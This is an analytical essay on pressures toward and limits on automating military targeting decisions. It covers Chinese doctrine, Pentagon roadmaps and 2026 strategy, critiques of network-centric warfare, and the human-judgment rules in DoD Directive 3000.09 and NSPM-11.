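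Chinese military writing gives American planners many reasons to worry. Chinese officers studied network-centric warfare closely and developed their own concept of "informationised" warfare, fought through networks and data. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that war was becoming informationised and that "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI shapes both weapons and command, was on the horizon. In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China should speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

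In a 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania found that some Chinese military thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which people can no longer keep up with the speed of combat. Adams had predicted nearly the same thing sixteen years earlier. Kania also showed that the Chinese thinkers closely followed American programmes and debates. Some of the apparently independent agreement that war will become too fast for people may therefore come from each country reading the other's forecasts.

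Articles by Chinese officers contribute to a debate and do not have the force of orders. The People's Liberation Army has reason to welcome automation, since its own newspapers have complained for years that many officers judge situations badly and struggle to make operational decisions. It also has an unusually strong reason to be careful, because the party insists on controlling the use of force and may dislike machines acting without permission as much as it dislikes officers doing so. At United Nations talks in 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. For example, a weapon that its operators could still switch off would not meet the definition.

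### The arguments in official American plans

The Pentagon has used nearly all of these arguments in documents from the past two decades, but the functions it proposes to automate have changed. In its 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, the Air Force expected people to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", and it said any further step would depend on legal and policy choices. Much of the plan's practical case was about manpower, because one pilot could control several aircraft.

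The Pentagon's roadmap for unmanned systems covering 2011 to 2036 called for more autonomy to reduce staffing, reliance on constant high-speed links and the length of the decision cycle. The first two aims require better navigation and self-management. Only the third creates pressure to automate decisions, and planners could meet it partly through faster analysis. The next major roadmap, for 2017 to 2042, made autonomy one of four themes, along with interoperability, network security and collaboration between people and machines.

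Such roadmaps are weak evidence of what armed forces will do. Officials write them partly to guide industry and justify budgets, and the roadmaps describe technology decades before anyone has to use it. They do show which arguments officials expect to persuade people.

Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 relies much more on speed and rivalry. It sets up seven leading projects, including Swarm Forge and a network of AI agents to support battle management, from planning campaigns to executing strikes. It also treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than deploying AI that does not do exactly what its users intend. Most of this urgency concerns how fast the Pentagon adopts software, not how fast a commander has to decide in battle. An army can install new software every month and still give an officer ten minutes to approve a strike. But hurried adoption leaves less time for the testing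 and training that Patriot's crews lacked.

The most direct official statement came in April 2026, when the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report on the unpublished document, the revision refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The revision thus treats speed and adversaries' advances as reasons to automate the decision itself as well as the work that leads up to it.

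The passage comes from a chapter on the future and does not authorise commanders to use such systems now. The same document acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This does not necessarily contradict the passage, because the official was describing present practice. Even so, the new doctrine makes it harder to treat human approval as a settled principle.

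### An unreliable picture

Proponents of the tempo argument assume that a network gives commanders a sound picture and that they only need to act on it faster. Critics of network-centric warfare doubted that the network provides such a picture. Gentry (2002), in *Doomed to Fail*, attacked "America's Blind Faith in Military Technology", as the article's subtitle puts it.

Critics found evidence for their doubts in the wars that followed. Before Operation Anaconda in March 2002, American forces concentrated their surveillance on a small mountainous area of eastern Afghanistan. Stephen Biddle of the Army War College found that they had located fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions before ground troops ran into them. A year later, Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's battalion seized a bridge over the Euphrates on the way to Baghdad. David Talbot reported in *MIT Technology Review* that Marcone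 had received almost no useful intelligence about its defenders. Marcone was then warned that one Iraqi brigade was approaching, but three attacked. The Americans won with tanks and heavy armour, which FCS planned to replace with information.

Sensors have improved greatly since 2003, and constant drone surveillance in Ukraine makes it hard to move vehicles near the front without being seen. The critics' point is now somewhat weaker in open country, but it still applies to decoys, people hiding indoors and identifying who someone is. When information is poor, automating the response makes a force act on its mistakes sooner without correcting them.

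Networks may also centralise command instead of freeing units to coordinate among themselves. Simonetti and Tripodi fear that a general who can see what a squad sees will start giving it orders. They compare the change to a coach becoming a chess player who moves each piece. This would damage mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to work out how.

Centralisation can create pressure for automation. A general who insists on approving every strike keeps a person in the loop, though a distant one, but also becomes a bottleneck. Frustrated staff may then blame human decision-making itself and ask for software, when the problem is that too many decisions go to one person.

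The trend toward automation also began before network-centric doctrine, so doctrine cannot explain all of it. Brookings' *In the Loop* points out that people started leaving the loop long before robots arrived. In the Second World War the Norden bombsight calculated when to release a B-17's bombs, and by the 1991 Gulf War a B-52's navigation computer could open the bomb bay and drop the weapons. In both cases people had already chosen the target, and the machines took over timing and aiming. The Aegis system, which automates air defence on warships, came closer to automating the decision because of missiles, well before Cebrowski and Garstka's article.

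Predictions that soldiers will become obsolete have a long history. In *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, Herr (2015) considers them exaggerated, based on past operations and the technology available in 2015. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the argument from technology is now weaker than the argument from history.

### What holds automation back

Commanders have reasons to resist pressure for more automation. They remain responsible under the law of war for distinguishing soldiers from civilians and avoiding excessive harm, and a drone cannot be punished in court. They also want their forces to do what they ordered. A few friendly-fire deaths can quickly outweigh years of arguments about tempo, as the Air Force's restrictions on Patriot in 2003 showed.

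The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for never making clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

The directive does not require a person in the loop, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes an Army colonel developing defences against drones who thought the policy forbade a use of autonomy that it expressly exempted from senior review. For a while, such misunderstandings may have held back automation more than the directive itself did.

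The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can watch and override it. If an operator orders drones to destroy the four tanks parked beside a bridge, the drones are semi-autonomous weapons, because those four tanks are a specific group. If the order is to destroy any tank that reaches the bridge, the drones are autonomous weapons, because a type of tank is not a specific group.

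The difference matters for orchestration software. The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator's sample order is to hold position unless a threat crosses a line. If armed vehicles received this order and it let them fire at whatever crossed, an ordinary-sounding instruction would make them autonomous weapons under the directive.

Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts several kinds:

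- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, also only against equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, so it does not restrict automated steering, navigation or surveillance, and it restricts software that marks targets for a person very little. It allows quick automation against incoming missiles, where the argument from tempo is strongest. The review mainly delays offensive weapons that would choose their own targets, where an error is hardest to excuse.

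The directive also requires the operator's screen to be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But it sets no minimum time for a decision, so a clearly labelled screen that gave the operator five seconds to object might comply.

The Pentagon's rules for weapons that lose their links became slightly less explicit between 2012 and 2023. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not to select new targets after losing contact with their operators. The 2023 version does not state this requirement. The practical effect may be small, since a weapon that selected new targets without contact would count as autonomous and need a review. The 2023 version also requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its intended time and area to stop or ask the operator for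 more input, but a weapon whose link is jammed can only stop.

Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 but added no major new limits. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and officials would cite tempo and rivalry to claim such a need. Legislative text recorded by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days and explain it. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions to the Pentagon about how it was carrying them out.

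The directive is under revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, so that the policy keeps pace with AI. The deadline fell on 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July, and no one seems to have reported a published replacement by early December. The 2023 text is therefore the latest known version, but the Pentagon may already have replaced it.

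NSPM-11 creates pressure both for and against more automation. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it keeps commanders at every level personally accountable and calls for autonomous weapons to respect the chain of command. It also directs officials to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, which may discourage suppliers from limiting what the armed forces do with their software. An annual review could lead to tighter rules after an accident, or to slightly looser ones each year as the technology improves.
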